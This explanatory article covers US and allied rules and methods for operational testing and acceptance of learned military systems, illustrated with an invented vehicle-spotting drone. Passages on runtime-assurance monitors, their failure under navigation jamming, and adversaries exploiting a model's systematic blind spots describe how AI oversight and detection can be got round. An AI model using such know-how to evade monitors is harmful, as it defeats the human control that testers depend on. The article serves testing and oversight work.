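# Operational Testing of AI-Enabled Defence Systems: How Acceptance Is Decided When Behaviour Cannot Be Fully Specified

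## Operational testing and why learned systems are hard to test

Operational testing is the stage of military procurement in which typical users operate a new system in near-combat conditions, so that officials can judge whether it works before buying it in quantity or fielding it. It applies to rifles and ships as well as software. In the United States, the Defense Department, which has used the name Department of War since 2025, sets the rules, and each military service has its own organisation to run the tests.

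Armed forces now also buy learned systems, in which engineers trained at least one function from data instead of writing it out as rules. *Definitions and Perspectives* (National Academies, 2023), part of a study of AI testing in the US Air Force, lists target identification, intelligence analysis, flight planning and cyber defence among the uses. There is no complete list of correct responses to check a learned system against, so acceptance has to rest on partial evidence: stated limits of use, test data that the developer has never seen, statistics, deliberate searches for failure, and the judgement of people independent of the developer.

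### What operational testing is for

Developmental testing comes first, when the developer and the programme office check whether the system meets its technical specification, for example whether a radio transmits at the stated power or an aircraft stays controllable at the stated speed. Operational testers then check whether the people who will use the system can carry out a mission with it. A radio can pass every bench measurement and still fail an infantry company on a night patrol, because soldiers cannot change channel with gloves on or the battery dies halfway through.

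The Defense Department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these tests, sets conditions that separate an operational test from a demonstration. The system must be the version that troops will receive, or one representative of it. Typical military users must operate it. The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations, so a company engineer cannot fix problems for the operator during the test unless an engineer would also do so in the field.

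Testers report up to four judgements, depending on the system; a transport aircraft, for example, needs no finding on lethality. *Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in a realistic environment, with enemy interference. Because the definition covers the whole unit, a sensor that detects targets well can still be judged ineffective if it overwhelms its crew with false alarms. *Operational suitability* is the degree to which the force can deploy the system and sustain it in the field. It covers reliability, maintenance, transport, safety and training. *Survivability* is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand an attack, including jamming or a cyberattack, and resume the mission. *Lethality* is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade its target; the department also counts damage beyond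 the intended target as part of lethality.

### From requirement to fielding decision

For a conventional system such as a new rifle, the process starts with a written requirement, in which representatives of the users state what the force needs. As of December 2024, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council validated requirements that several services shared. A tester cannot measure "must fire reliably in mud and heat", so a team of testers, users, intelligence staff and technical specialists helps turn it into a measure such as the maximum number of stoppages per thousand rounds. The minimum acceptable value is the threshold. It is an acceptance criterion if officials fix it before the test and the evidence must meet it for the rifle to be bought or fielded.

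The programme manager, who is responsible for the rifle's cost, schedule and performance, charters that team. The manager and the team agree on a test and evaluation master plan, which sets out the tests' objectives, methods and resources, and the decisions each test informs. The operational test agency, the organisation within each service that plans and runs operational tests, then writes a detailed plan for each event. The agency reports to the head of its service, not to the programme manager, whose schedule a bad result would damage.

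Large programmes, and others that attract special interest, go on an oversight list. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test director) oversees operational testing by law and reports to the Secretary and Congress. For listed programmes, the test director must approve both the master plan and the test plan, and the agency may not start testing until the director has found them adequate. Trained troops then use the rifle in the field. If the agency loses data that the plan required, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement for that data.

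The agency and the director's staff analyse the results separately. The agency writes its report, and for programmes on the list the director sends an independent one to the Secretary's office, the congressional defence committees and the milestone decision authority. This authority is the official who decides whether a programme may go on to its next stage, including full production or fielding. The Defense Department treats the test reports as information for that decision, so it can still buy a system with known faults.

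The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how aircraft are traditionally tested. A system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, while one that passes goes to the field, but it often needs years of further work before it can perform all its intended missions.

### The XM16E1 rifle

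The XM16E1, the Army's early version of the M16 rifle, shows why realistic testing matters. The Army first bought the rifle from Colt's in limited numbers, but the war in Vietnam made it the basic infantry rifle before anyone had tested it thoroughly.

Manufacturers first loaded the rifle's cartridges with IMR, a propellant made of small extruded tubes. In 1964 the Army also approved ball propellant, which has roughly spherical grains, based on firings in which nobody measured the cyclic rate, the speed at which the rifle fires on automatic. Ball propellant pushed that rate above the specified limit, and more stoppages followed. A Colt's representative had told the committee coordinating the rifle programme about the higher rate in March 1964, before the approval.

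Colt's nevertheless went on using only IMR cartridges in acceptance tests of new rifles, and the government allowed it. The company had told the Army that more than half the rifles would fail on cyclic rate if it tested with both propellants. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) found that troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds by September 1966, 89 million of them loaded with ball propellant. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) concurred with the finding. The rifles had therefore passed with a cartridge that made up at most about a tenth of the rounds soldiers fired.

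These were factory acceptance tests, not operational tests by troops. The propellant also does not explain every fault. The U.S. Army panel attributed the most serious one, a spent case stuck in the chamber, to corroded chambers, worn parts and poor cleaning. Those are failures of suitability, and realistic trials could have exposed them too. The Army learned in June 1963 that the rifle needed a chamber brush but awarded no contract for one until May 1966. Only two of roughly 250 tests of the weapon took place in the tropics, the only environment in which soldiers had used it in combat.

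Figures for later M16s show how much the setting matters. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968) compared results from several sources. The rifles averaged 1,922 rounds per malfunction in the factory's acceptance firing but 296 in a field test in Panama, where they malfunctioned about six and a half times as often. Reports from Southeast Asia gave an average of 12,400, but only on the doubtful assumption that soldiers at war had reported every malfunction.

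By then Colt's had redesigned the buffer, which cushions the mechanism's recoil. Bruno and colleagues found that with the new buffer the rifle was less reliable with IMR propellant than with ball. Reliability depended on the combination of rifle, cartridge and climate, so a test of one combination was a poor guide to another.

### How a model learns its task

The same dependence on conditions is much harder to manage when engineers cannot say what the system responds to. In an invented example, an army wants a drone with a camera and an image model, a program that reports what a picture shows. The army requires a miss rate of at most 5 percent, meaning that the model may fail to report no more than one in twenty of the armoured vehicles in view. This requirement applies within a stated operating envelope, the range of places, weather, targets, opponents and uses for which the developer claims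 that performance. The envelope might include farmland in daylight and exclude snow.

The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. To set them, the developer collects pictures, and annotators draw a box around every armoured vehicle. A training program runs a picture through the formula, compares the answer with the annotators' boxes and computes an error. It then shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the whole collection many times. In symbols, training searches for the numbers *w* that make the average error small:

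(1/n) × Σ error( f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ, w) is the model's answer and n is the number of pictures. No term in the expression stands for tracks, turrets or gun barrels, and the expression constrains the model only on those n pictures. Nobody chose the answers the formula gives on other pictures, though they are often right, which is why the method is worth using.

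A good score during training is therefore weak evidence by itself. The National Academies point out that such scores describe performance relative to the training data, and are valid for operations only if that data represents the conditions of use. They ask for data that is both sound, meaning that each picture is a legitimate example of what the camera could see, and complete, meaning that the collection covers everything it could see. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because there are few pictures of rare events and none of events that have not yet happened.

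The National Academies concluded from this that test processes that had served the Air Force well for some 70 years were not designed for AI and fail when testers apply them to it. The Defense Department's 2024 instruction, however, keeps the same basic framework for AI-enabled systems and refers testers to a separate manual for the details.

### Three problems under one name

The phrase "cannot be fully specified" covers three different difficulties with a learned system's behaviour, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

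**Nobody can write the full requirement.** A stall warning can have a complete rule, such as sounding the alarm below a given airspeed at a given wing angle. An equivalent rule for the drone would have to give the right answer for every possible picture. A greyscale picture of one million pixels, with 256 shades each, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, but engineers have no rule that picks out the ones with an armoured vehicle in them. If they had one, they could program it instead of training the system.

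The requirement is given largely through examples, which leave gaps. Unless somebody decides whether to count a burnt-out hull, a self-propelled gun or a tank under a tarpaulin on a railway wagon, the annotators will decide by habit. The 5 percent figure does not fill these gaps, because it is a rate over many vehicles and does not specify which ones the model may miss. One model might miss vehicles more or less at random, while another might miss every vehicle parked against a wall. Both could meet the requirement, but an enemy who noticed the second model's weakness could hide vehicles from it by parking them against walls.

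**Nobody can test every case.** Suppose that eight conditions affect the drone's performance, including light, height, terrain and camouflage, and that each has five settings. Flying once in each of the 390,625 combinations would take more than a century at ten flights a day.

Conventional weapons also face more conditions than anyone can test, but known physics relates one condition to another. If a shell behaves as predicted at two ranges, a tester can estimate with some confidence what it will do in between. Learned systems are harder to test because, according to the Defense Department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and no underlying theory supports an estimate between test points. A drone that finds a tank at 300 metres and again at 400 metres may lose it at 350, when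 a shadow falls differently. Given enough flights, testers can still use statistics to put bounds on the average miss rate, but not to guarantee that the drone will find the tank in a particular untested image.

Test results for a model may not hold after it is retrained. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the pictures in random order, so two runs on the same collection can produce two models with the same average score but different mistakes. Developers can sometimes fix the random choices and repeat a run exactly, but this helps little in service, where they retrain because conditions have changed, and the data with them. The National Academies therefore treat each retrained model as a new version that must be evaluated again.

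**Sometimes nobody knows what the correct output was.** On a test range, testers know where the vehicles are because they put them there. Over a real front line, the model may report a vehicle under trees that nobody ever goes to check, and annotators may disagree about what the same dozen grey pixels show. The miss rate is the number of armoured vehicles missed divided by the number present, so if nobody knows how many were present, the rate remains uncertain even after many hours of flying.

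Other tasks are even harder to test. If a model recommends one of three roads for a convoy and the convoy arrives safely, the testers learn something about that road but not whether another would have been better. Driving another road the next day would be a different test because conditions may have changed.

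## What the rules require before a system is accepted

These difficulties remain under the US rules. The rules specify what evidence a programme must collect about a learned system and which officials must review it, but each programme sets its own required level of performance.

The most detailed of these rules is the Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The department's general instruction on operational testing, numbered 5000.98, covers every kind of system and refers AI programmes to the manual. Both took effect on the same day in December 2024. The manual adds requirements for AI-enabled systems and for autonomous ones, which have the authority to make decisions without a human. It binds programme managers and test agencies throughout the department, though the test director may approve exceptions for programmes on the oversight list.

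The manual applies to purchases through any of the department's acquisition routes, to missile defence, and to programmes under special secrecy rules. The department wrote it mainly for supervised learning, because it considers test procedures most mature there. In supervised learning, developers train a model on labelled examples, such as the drone's pictures. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning.

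### From the data to the complete system

A fault can enter through the data, the model or the way the model works with the rest of the system, and the manual covers each level separately.

A programme must have a plan for managing and validating its data. The plan identifies the training and test datasets, including an independent test dataset that the developer never receives. It also documents how the programme prepared the data, what the data is unsuitable for, and how new data will reach the model later. If a drone's plan showed that every picture of a tank came from one training ground in summer, testers would know where to look for weaknesses before the first flight.

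In model testing, testers run the trained model by itself, for example on stored pictures in a laboratory. They can track bias, security and instability during training, including under deliberate attack. They can also map what the model does to what the force needs, since finding vehicles in pictures is useful only if it warns a unit in time. Under the manual, testing "may include" these activities, but the data plan and the tests of the complete system are mandatory. A programme could therefore do little testing of the model alone and still comply.

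Operational testers evaluate the complete system, including the model, camera, aircraft, radio link and crew working together. They must consider the effect of compressing the model, which engineers typically do by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a small onboard computer. A drone model that missed 4 percent of vehicles on a laboratory server might miss 7 percent after compression, so the laboratory figure could not settle whether the model met the requirement.

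Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors and describe emergent behaviour, which arises unexpectedly when components interact. For example, if the autopilot turns towards each vehicle the model reports, a false alarm would send the drone away from its search area, and the drone would miss real vehicles that the model could have recognised. Neither component would have malfunctioned, and testing each separately would not reveal the problem.

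### What a test strategy must contain

The programme sets out its approach in the master plan or an equivalent test strategy. The manual lists what the strategy must contain for a learned system. The table below gives the main items, with their application to the invented drone in the right-hand column.

| Required content | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| Metrics for the model, and a method for deriving others from the mission | Miss rate, false alarms per flight hour, time from detection to warning |
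| A process for building and maintaining the test data | Who photographs new vehicle types, and how often |
| Data cards and model cards, short documents on the data's origins and the model's limits | A note that the model has never seen snow |
| Simulation, including of rare and dangerous conditions | Artificial pictures of vehicles in burning woodland |
| An evaluation of the crew and the system together | Whether the crew notices when the model stops working well |
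| A safety evaluation of functions that depend on AI | What the aircraft does if the model stops responding |
| Measures to evaluate again after fielding | Miss rate after the army fits a new camera |
| A monitoring plan for changes that may require more tests | Reports that the enemy has changed its camouflage |

The strategy must also show that the system conforms to the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of them, that a system be *governable*, means the design must let people disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

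For the model, the manual names three metrics as examples. *Accuracy* is the share of all the model's answers that are correct. *Precision* is the share of reported vehicles that are real, and *recall* is the share of real vehicles that the model reports:

precision = true detections / (true detections + false alarms)

recall = true detections / (true detections + misses)

The miss rate is one minus recall, so a limit of 5 percent means a recall of at least 95 percent.

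Suppose testers use 10,000 pictures, of which 200 contain one armoured vehicle each. The model finds 190 of the vehicles and raises false alarms on 310 of the other pictures. Its recall is 95 percent, which meets the requirement, but its precision is only 38 percent, so most of its reports are wrong. Its accuracy is 96.8 percent. A model that never reported a vehicle would be useless, yet its accuracy on the same pictures would be 98 percent. A programme that reports all three metrics supplies useful evidence, but somebody still has to decide which metric matters and what value is good enough.

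For a learned system, the operational test agency's plan for each event must also state how the training data relates to the test data, which of the test data is synthetic, and when and how often the developer trains the model, including during the test. If the developer retrained a drone's model between two days of flying, testers could not simply combine the results from both days.

### Access to the developer's work

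Testers need to see how the developer produced the model, which a company may regard as its most valuable property. The manual therefore has test organisations work with the programme manager on what the contract should provide. This includes access to the developer's computing environment, its training and validation data, the model's structure and trained parameters, and the settings used in training. The access should be detailed enough for testers to evaluate the developer's own performance results. Testers should also obtain safety documents and software emulations, which imitate parts of the system so that testers can run it elsewhere.

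Suppose the drone's developer reports a miss rate of 3 percent. With access to the data, testers might discover that the developer took its training and test pictures from the same videos, so the model was tested on almost identical views of the tanks it was trained on. They could not tell from the reported figure alone that the test was flawed.

The manual binds officials, not companies, so the developer's obligations come mainly from the contract. The programme manager must make the datasets, the trained models and the associated data rights available to the test team. If the contract omits the trained parameters, the manager has to negotiate for them later with the only company that has them. The Defense Department's Instruction 5000.98 requires test planning to begin alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough to influence the contract and the requirements.

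### Who sets the pass mark

The Defense Department's manual sets no minimum accuracy, maximum miss rate or required confidence level. Its closest provision lets developers repeat the training and checking of a model until it reaches "the required performance metrics as defined during the requirements management process". The people who write and approve the requirement therefore set the number. The working group of testers, users and specialists helps to choose the metrics, and for a learned system it must include AI experts. Under Instruction 5000.98, the test director also advises the Joint Requirements Oversight Council and can use that role to press for requirements that testers can measure.

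The process that sets the number has changed. On 15 January 2026 a Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the older system for joint requirements, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, the department's school for procurement staff. The manual's wording did not have to change, because it refers only to "the requirements management process".

A single threshold for every system would make little sense, because the manual covers everything from image models to missile defence. A miss rate of 5 percent might be tolerable for a scouting drone whose crew also searches by eye, but disastrous for a sensor that warns a ship of incoming missiles. The drawback is that the manual sets no minimum standard. If the drone's developer could only get the miss rate down to 8 percent, the army could relax the requirement to 10 percent or remove woodland from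 the operating envelope, and the programme would still comply with the manual provided it documented the evidence properly.

The operational test agency must define separate criteria for deciding whether the test covered enough. The manual gives two examples. One compares the test data with the training data, because a test on pictures nearly identical to the training pictures reveals little about how the system handles new ones. The other checks whether combinations of conditions that occur in the field also occur in the data. For instance, a collection might include pictures taken in rain and pictures taken under low sun, but none taken in both.

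Neither measure has a required value. The manual calls for the independent dataset to grow until it covers the operational space "with statistical significance", but doesn't specify a significance level. One miss among 20 vehicles and 100 misses among 2,000 both give a miss rate of 5 percent, but the larger test is far stronger evidence. The agency has to decide how many vehicles are enough and defend that choice, to the test director if the programme is on the oversight list.

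### Weapons that select their own targets

A drone that reports vehicles to its crew would become an autonomous weapon if it carried a warhead and, once switched on, could choose and attack vehicles without further action by an operator. The Defense Department's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) governs such weapons, and the manual requires test plans to comply with it wherever it applies.

The directive requires developmental and operational tests to show that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, meaning people who observe what it does and change their behaviour in response. A team playing the enemy would therefore have to be free to exploit what it learned about the armed drone, for instance by parking every vehicle against a wall on the second day.

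The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, especially those that could cause an unintended engagement, such as an attack on a farmer's tractor. Engineers can work on probability and consequences separately. More varied training pictures may make the model less likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, while a rule that the drone abandons its attack if it leaves its assigned area limits the damage when the model does make a mistake.

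The directive's definition of failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes it, includes failures caused by human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions and degraded communications. An evaluation that covered only the image model would leave most of these causes untested.

Because "minimise" sets no limit, the directive, like the manual, relies on officials' judgement. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding, and reviewers consider whether the weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions. According to Breaking Defense, the Deputy Secretary can waive most of this review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy when the department reissued it in 2023, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

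### Guidebooks for earlier testing

Two guidebooks from the Defense Department's office for developmental testing offer more practical advice. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that testers examine early how people and the system work together, along with emergent behaviour and calibrated trust, which means that users rely on the system as far as its performance justifies. Early results can still change the design or the plan for how troops will use the system. For example, if crews stopped searching for themselves whenever the drone's model was running, the army might change their procedures instead of retraining the model.

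The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) addresses systems in which human operators have a much smaller role or none. Both guidebooks are advisory, so a programme manager may depart from them, but the manual's requirement for a data plan is binding.

The advice can still affect acceptance, because Instruction 5000.98 directs operational testers to use as much relevant developmental data as they can. They must first follow a formal process to decide whether the data is suitable. They must also review data they have already accepted if later changes to hardware or software, such as retraining, may have affected it.

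### What was in force in 2026

The test director's office announced in March 2026 that these rules would change. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to Congress promised to "reexamine and overhaul" the department's test policy, guidance and manuals, and committed the office to rigorous statistics. It also proposed greatly reducing, or even eliminating, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Combining the stages can expose faults while they are still cheap to correct, but it also makes test data for a learned system harder to keep from the developer, because the developer takes part in more of the tests.

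The overhaul had not replaced the main documents by the end of the summer. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Defense Department's official list of rules, still showed the manual with its original date and no amendments. In early September, the department's list of instructions showed 5000.98 unchanged. It also still included Instruction 5000.89, a general test policy from 2020, although 5000.98 had superseded its provisions on operational testing.

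Directive 3000.09 is less settled. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 13 August the Defense Department's list of directives still showed the January 2023 version, so anyone applying that text to a later decision has to check whether a new one has replaced it. Annual review is itself a large change, since Horowitz had attributed the 2023 edition to a rule that required the department to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years.

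Congress has begun to put parts of the policy into law, which a Secretary cannot rewrite as he can a directive. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a research institute. Legislative text summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, would require the Secretary to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it and its expected duration. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a further defence bill, from mid-2026, that would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons that summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

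Outsiders, however, can see less of how the department applies its rules. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation after the test director's office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Because the manual sets no common pass mark, readers need reports on a given programme to know how demanding its requirement was and whether the system met it.

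### Britain, India and NATO

Other governments have issued their own rules. The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It emphasises personal responsibility and requires the ministry's organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how those organisations apply its ethical principles.

India's defence ministry launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and its review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard in 2023. The Indian and NATO principles list qualities such as reliability but do not set the level a system must reach, so an army buying the drone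 under either would still have to choose its own maximum miss rate.

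## How to write a criterion for behaviour that cannot be listed

An acceptance criterion that sets only a maximum miss rate leaves out many other failures. A drone could meet it and still swamp its crew with false alarms, stray out of its assigned area or stop working in fog without warning. For learned systems, engineers can rarely close these gaps by writing down what the system must do in each situation.

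The Defense Department's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that must grasp a tool without hitting anything else. A rule that the arm shall not contact objects also forbids it to touch the tool, while a rule that it shall avoid listed objects does not cover an unlisted coffee cup left on the bench. Engineers may then delete every detailed requirement about behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with little more than a general aim.

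An army can set an acceptance criterion in five ways that don't require a list of correct responses. It can set a maximum error rate within a stated operating envelope, prohibit a few outcomes absolutely, compare the system with whatever it replaces, require the system to detect when it has left its envelope, or judge a structured argument that the system is fit for use. A bad system can still pass under any of these criteria.

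### A limit on errors within a stated envelope

Limits on a learned model's errors can be specific. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a research project on emergency braking in which a model recognises pedestrians in camera images from a simulated car. The limits apply only to pedestrians on or near the road when radar data indicates a collision less than four seconds away. Within 50 metres, the model may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it must be 93 percent accurate, locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres and average no more than one false alarm per thousand images.

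The model must also not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once in 99 percent of five-picture sequences, which last half a second each. This limit is stricter than it looks. A model that missed 7 percent of the time, with each miss independent, would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4 percent of sequences, four times the permitted share. The true share could be higher because real misses tend to cluster: whatever hides a pedestrian in one picture is usually still there in the next.

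The drone's requirement raises the same issue. Its 5 percent limit applies to vehicles, not pictures, so somebody must decide whether one report during a ten-second pass counts as finding the vehicle.

The braking team treated misses and false alarms as separate hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but the pedestrian is likely to die if the car hits them. Needless braking is somewhat less severe, but the driver cannot counteract it. A single measure that combines the two errors would hide this difference.

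### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models examine the same 1,000 pictures, of which 100 contain one armoured vehicle each. Accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 pictures, recall over only the 100 real vehicles, and precision over only the vehicles each model reports.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 95 | 65 |
| Vehicles missed | 5 | 35 |
| False alarms | 35 | 5 |
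| Empty pictures correctly passed over | 865 | 895 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Recall | 95% | 65% |
| Precision | 73% | 93% |

Each model is wrong 40 times, so a tester cannot choose between them on accuracy. Only Model A meets the 5 percent limit on misses. A commander who fears a surprise attack by tanks would choose Model A, while one who has to send a scarce patrol to check every report might prefer Model B.

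They could even be the same model at two settings. An image model typically gives each possible vehicle a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which it reports a vehicle. A lower cut-off finds more vehicles but also raises more false alarms. The criterion therefore has to limit both misses and false alarms at the same cut-off. Otherwise a developer could quote the miss rate from one cut-off and the false-alarm rate from another.

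Developers often combine precision and recall into an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean, which weights them equally. Model B misses 35 vehicles, while a model with its precision and recall swapped would miss 7 and have the same F1 score. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that in most real missions decision makers would prefer one of two models with equal F1 scores over the other.

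Precision has a further complication, because it depends on how common vehicles are in the place where the drone flies. Let *r* be the recall, *f* the share of empty pictures that cause a false alarm, and *p* the share of pictures that contain a vehicle. Then:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

For Model A, *r* is 0.95 and *f* is 35/900, or about 0.039. In the test, one picture in ten contained a vehicle, and precision was 73 percent. If only one picture in a thousand contains a vehicle over a real front, the same model's precision falls to 2.4 percent, or about 41 false alarms for every vehicle found. A drone that examined one picture a second would produce about 140 false alarms and three or four correct reports an hour. To make half of the reports correct, the developer would have to cut false alarms from one in 26 empty pictures to about one in 1,050 without reducing recall.

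A required precision means little unless the criterion also fixes how common vehicles are in the test. A limit on false alarms per flight hour over empty ground avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many vehicles the testers put out.

The average miss rate depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose 90 percent of the test vehicles stand in open fields, where the model misses 3 percent, and the rest stand at the edges of woods, where it misses 20 percent. The average is 4.7 percent, low enough for the model to pass. An enemy who puts half of his vehicles at the edges of woods raises the average to 11.5 percent. The criterion therefore needs a limit for each important condition as well as for the average.

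### When a good score does not help the mission

A model can meet every technical limit and still be of little use to its operators. The Defense Department's AI guidebook illustrates this with an imaginary chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the developer for detecting attacks, the developer will penalise misses heavily in training, and false alarms may become so frequent that troops cannot use the device.

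Technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations, according to *Safe and Effective*, Josh Wallin's March 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report therefore recommends that programme offices start talking to testers and operators early and keep revising the key metrics with them, as commercial AI developers do.

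Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports an example Wallin gave at the launch. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, had developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Test pilots did switch it off, ending the test, in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation. Winning in simulation was a poor predictor of whether a pilot would leave the program running.

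This single case does not show how often technical and operational results diverge, but it does support including at least one measure of the mission itself, such as how many vehicles the crew and the drone find together. Continually revising the metrics is also risky, because a programme office that can change them after seeing results can choose those the system already passes. The metrics can change during development, but they must be fixed before the operational test if they are to serve as acceptance criteria.

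### A prohibition enforced by a monitor

For some outcomes, such as a drone crossing a neutral country's border, the only acceptable error rate is zero, which testers cannot demonstrate for a learned system by sampling. Engineers can instead put ordinary software between the learned part and the controls, where it can override the learned part. This is a form of *runtime assurance*. The Defense Department's autonomy guidebook describes it as a deterministic wrapper that can guide the system to a safe state. Deterministic means that the same readings always produce the same response.

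Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres a second, needs three seconds to turn round and knows its position to within 15 metres. A monitor that turns it back 75 metres before the boundary will keep it inside, whatever the image model does. Engineers can check a rule that simple line by line, but they cannot check the image model's millions of parameters that way.

The guarantee depends on an accurate measurement of the drone's position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation and the position error grows to 500 metres, a 75-metre margin is too small. The criterion therefore has to specify what the monitor does when it cannot establish the drone's position.

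A monitor can also enforce only what it can measure. It can keep the drone inside an area because the boundary is a set of coordinates. To ensure that the model never reports a tractor as a tank, the monitor would have to tell the two apart itself, which is the problem the developer trained the model to solve.

Prohibitions also don't establish that a system is useful, since a drone that never takes off would comply with a ban on crossing a border. The monitor can also introduce new failures. For example, the image model might keep steering the drone towards a vehicle just outside the boundary, and the monitor might keep turning it back, until the battery ran out. The Defense Department's AI guidebook therefore recommends that testers check for such harmful interactions, and verify that the system switches to the fallback in time and that the fallback can perform the required task.

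### A comparison with whatever the system replaces

If nobody can justify a particular limit on the miss rate, such as 5 percent, the criterion can compare the system with the existing method. An army whose soldiers now search drone video by eye would gain from a model that found more vehicles in the same time. The Defense Department's autonomy guidebook recommends using proficiency standards for human operators as baselines, but acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist.

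The department's AI guidebook is more sceptical of criteria based on human performance. A requirement that a system detect targets "as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one, and to typical performance or the worst. Suppose ten trained observers watch the same video and miss 9 percent of the vehicles on average, and the best misses 4 percent. A model that misses 6 percent beats the average observer but not the best, so it could pass or fail depending on how officials interpret the requirement. A testable criterion has to name the group of observers, the video, the time allowed and the statistic used for the comparison.

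A comparison of averages can still mislead, because a model that matches the average soldier could leave the force as a whole missing more. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the Defense Department, points out that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, so they might fail across a whole force at once. If two soldiers search the same ground and each independently misses one vehicle in 20, both will miss only about one in 400. Two drones running the same model over the same view may both miss the same one in 20.

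### A requirement to recognise the edge of the envelope

An image model normally produces an answer for any picture, even one of a snowfield when its training pictures contained no snow. A criterion can require the system to detect such cases and then stop reporting or hand over to the crew. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) has a checklist for requirements that includes what the system does outside the model's safe operating bounds.

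The braking project has a requirement of this kind: its model must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A separate detector looks for unfamiliar pictures. A common way to build such a detector is to train a second program to compress pictures into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The program reconstructs familiar pictures well and strange ones badly, so a large error is a warning. The Defense Department's AI guidebook suggests other signs of trouble, such as an answer that changes when somebody alters the picture very slightly.

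These checks are statistical, unlike a check on coordinates, and will sometimes be wrong. They also look for unfamiliar images, which are not always outside the envelope. The detector might miss a dusting of snow on pale stubble, which is outside the envelope, and flag a new paint scheme on a tank in a summer field, which is inside it. Testers therefore have to measure how often the drone fails to warn outside the envelope and how often it warns needlessly inside it.

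A developer could improve the model's score by making it withdraw needlessly. Suppose a test includes 1,000 vehicles, all within the envelope, and the model stops reporting for the 200 hardest. It misses 24 of the other 800, a rate of 3 percent. If the crew finds only half of the 200 by eye, the crew and the drone together miss 124 vehicles, or 12.4 percent. The criterion can prevent this by counting vehicles as missed if they are in view while the model has withdrawn.

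Stopping may also be dangerous. A scouting drone can circle while its crew takes over the search, but a missile-warning sensor that shuts down leaves a ship without warning of an attack.

### An assurance case judged as a whole

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. For the drone, the case might cite flight results for the miss rate, the data plan for the claim that the test pictures represent the envelope, and an analysis of the monitor's code for the claim that the aircraft stays in its area.

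In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues proposed this approach for the Defense Department, where most of them work. Their top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers first define the supporting claims, the evidence those claims need and the method for accepting the case. They then test and improve the system until stakeholders accept the argument. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

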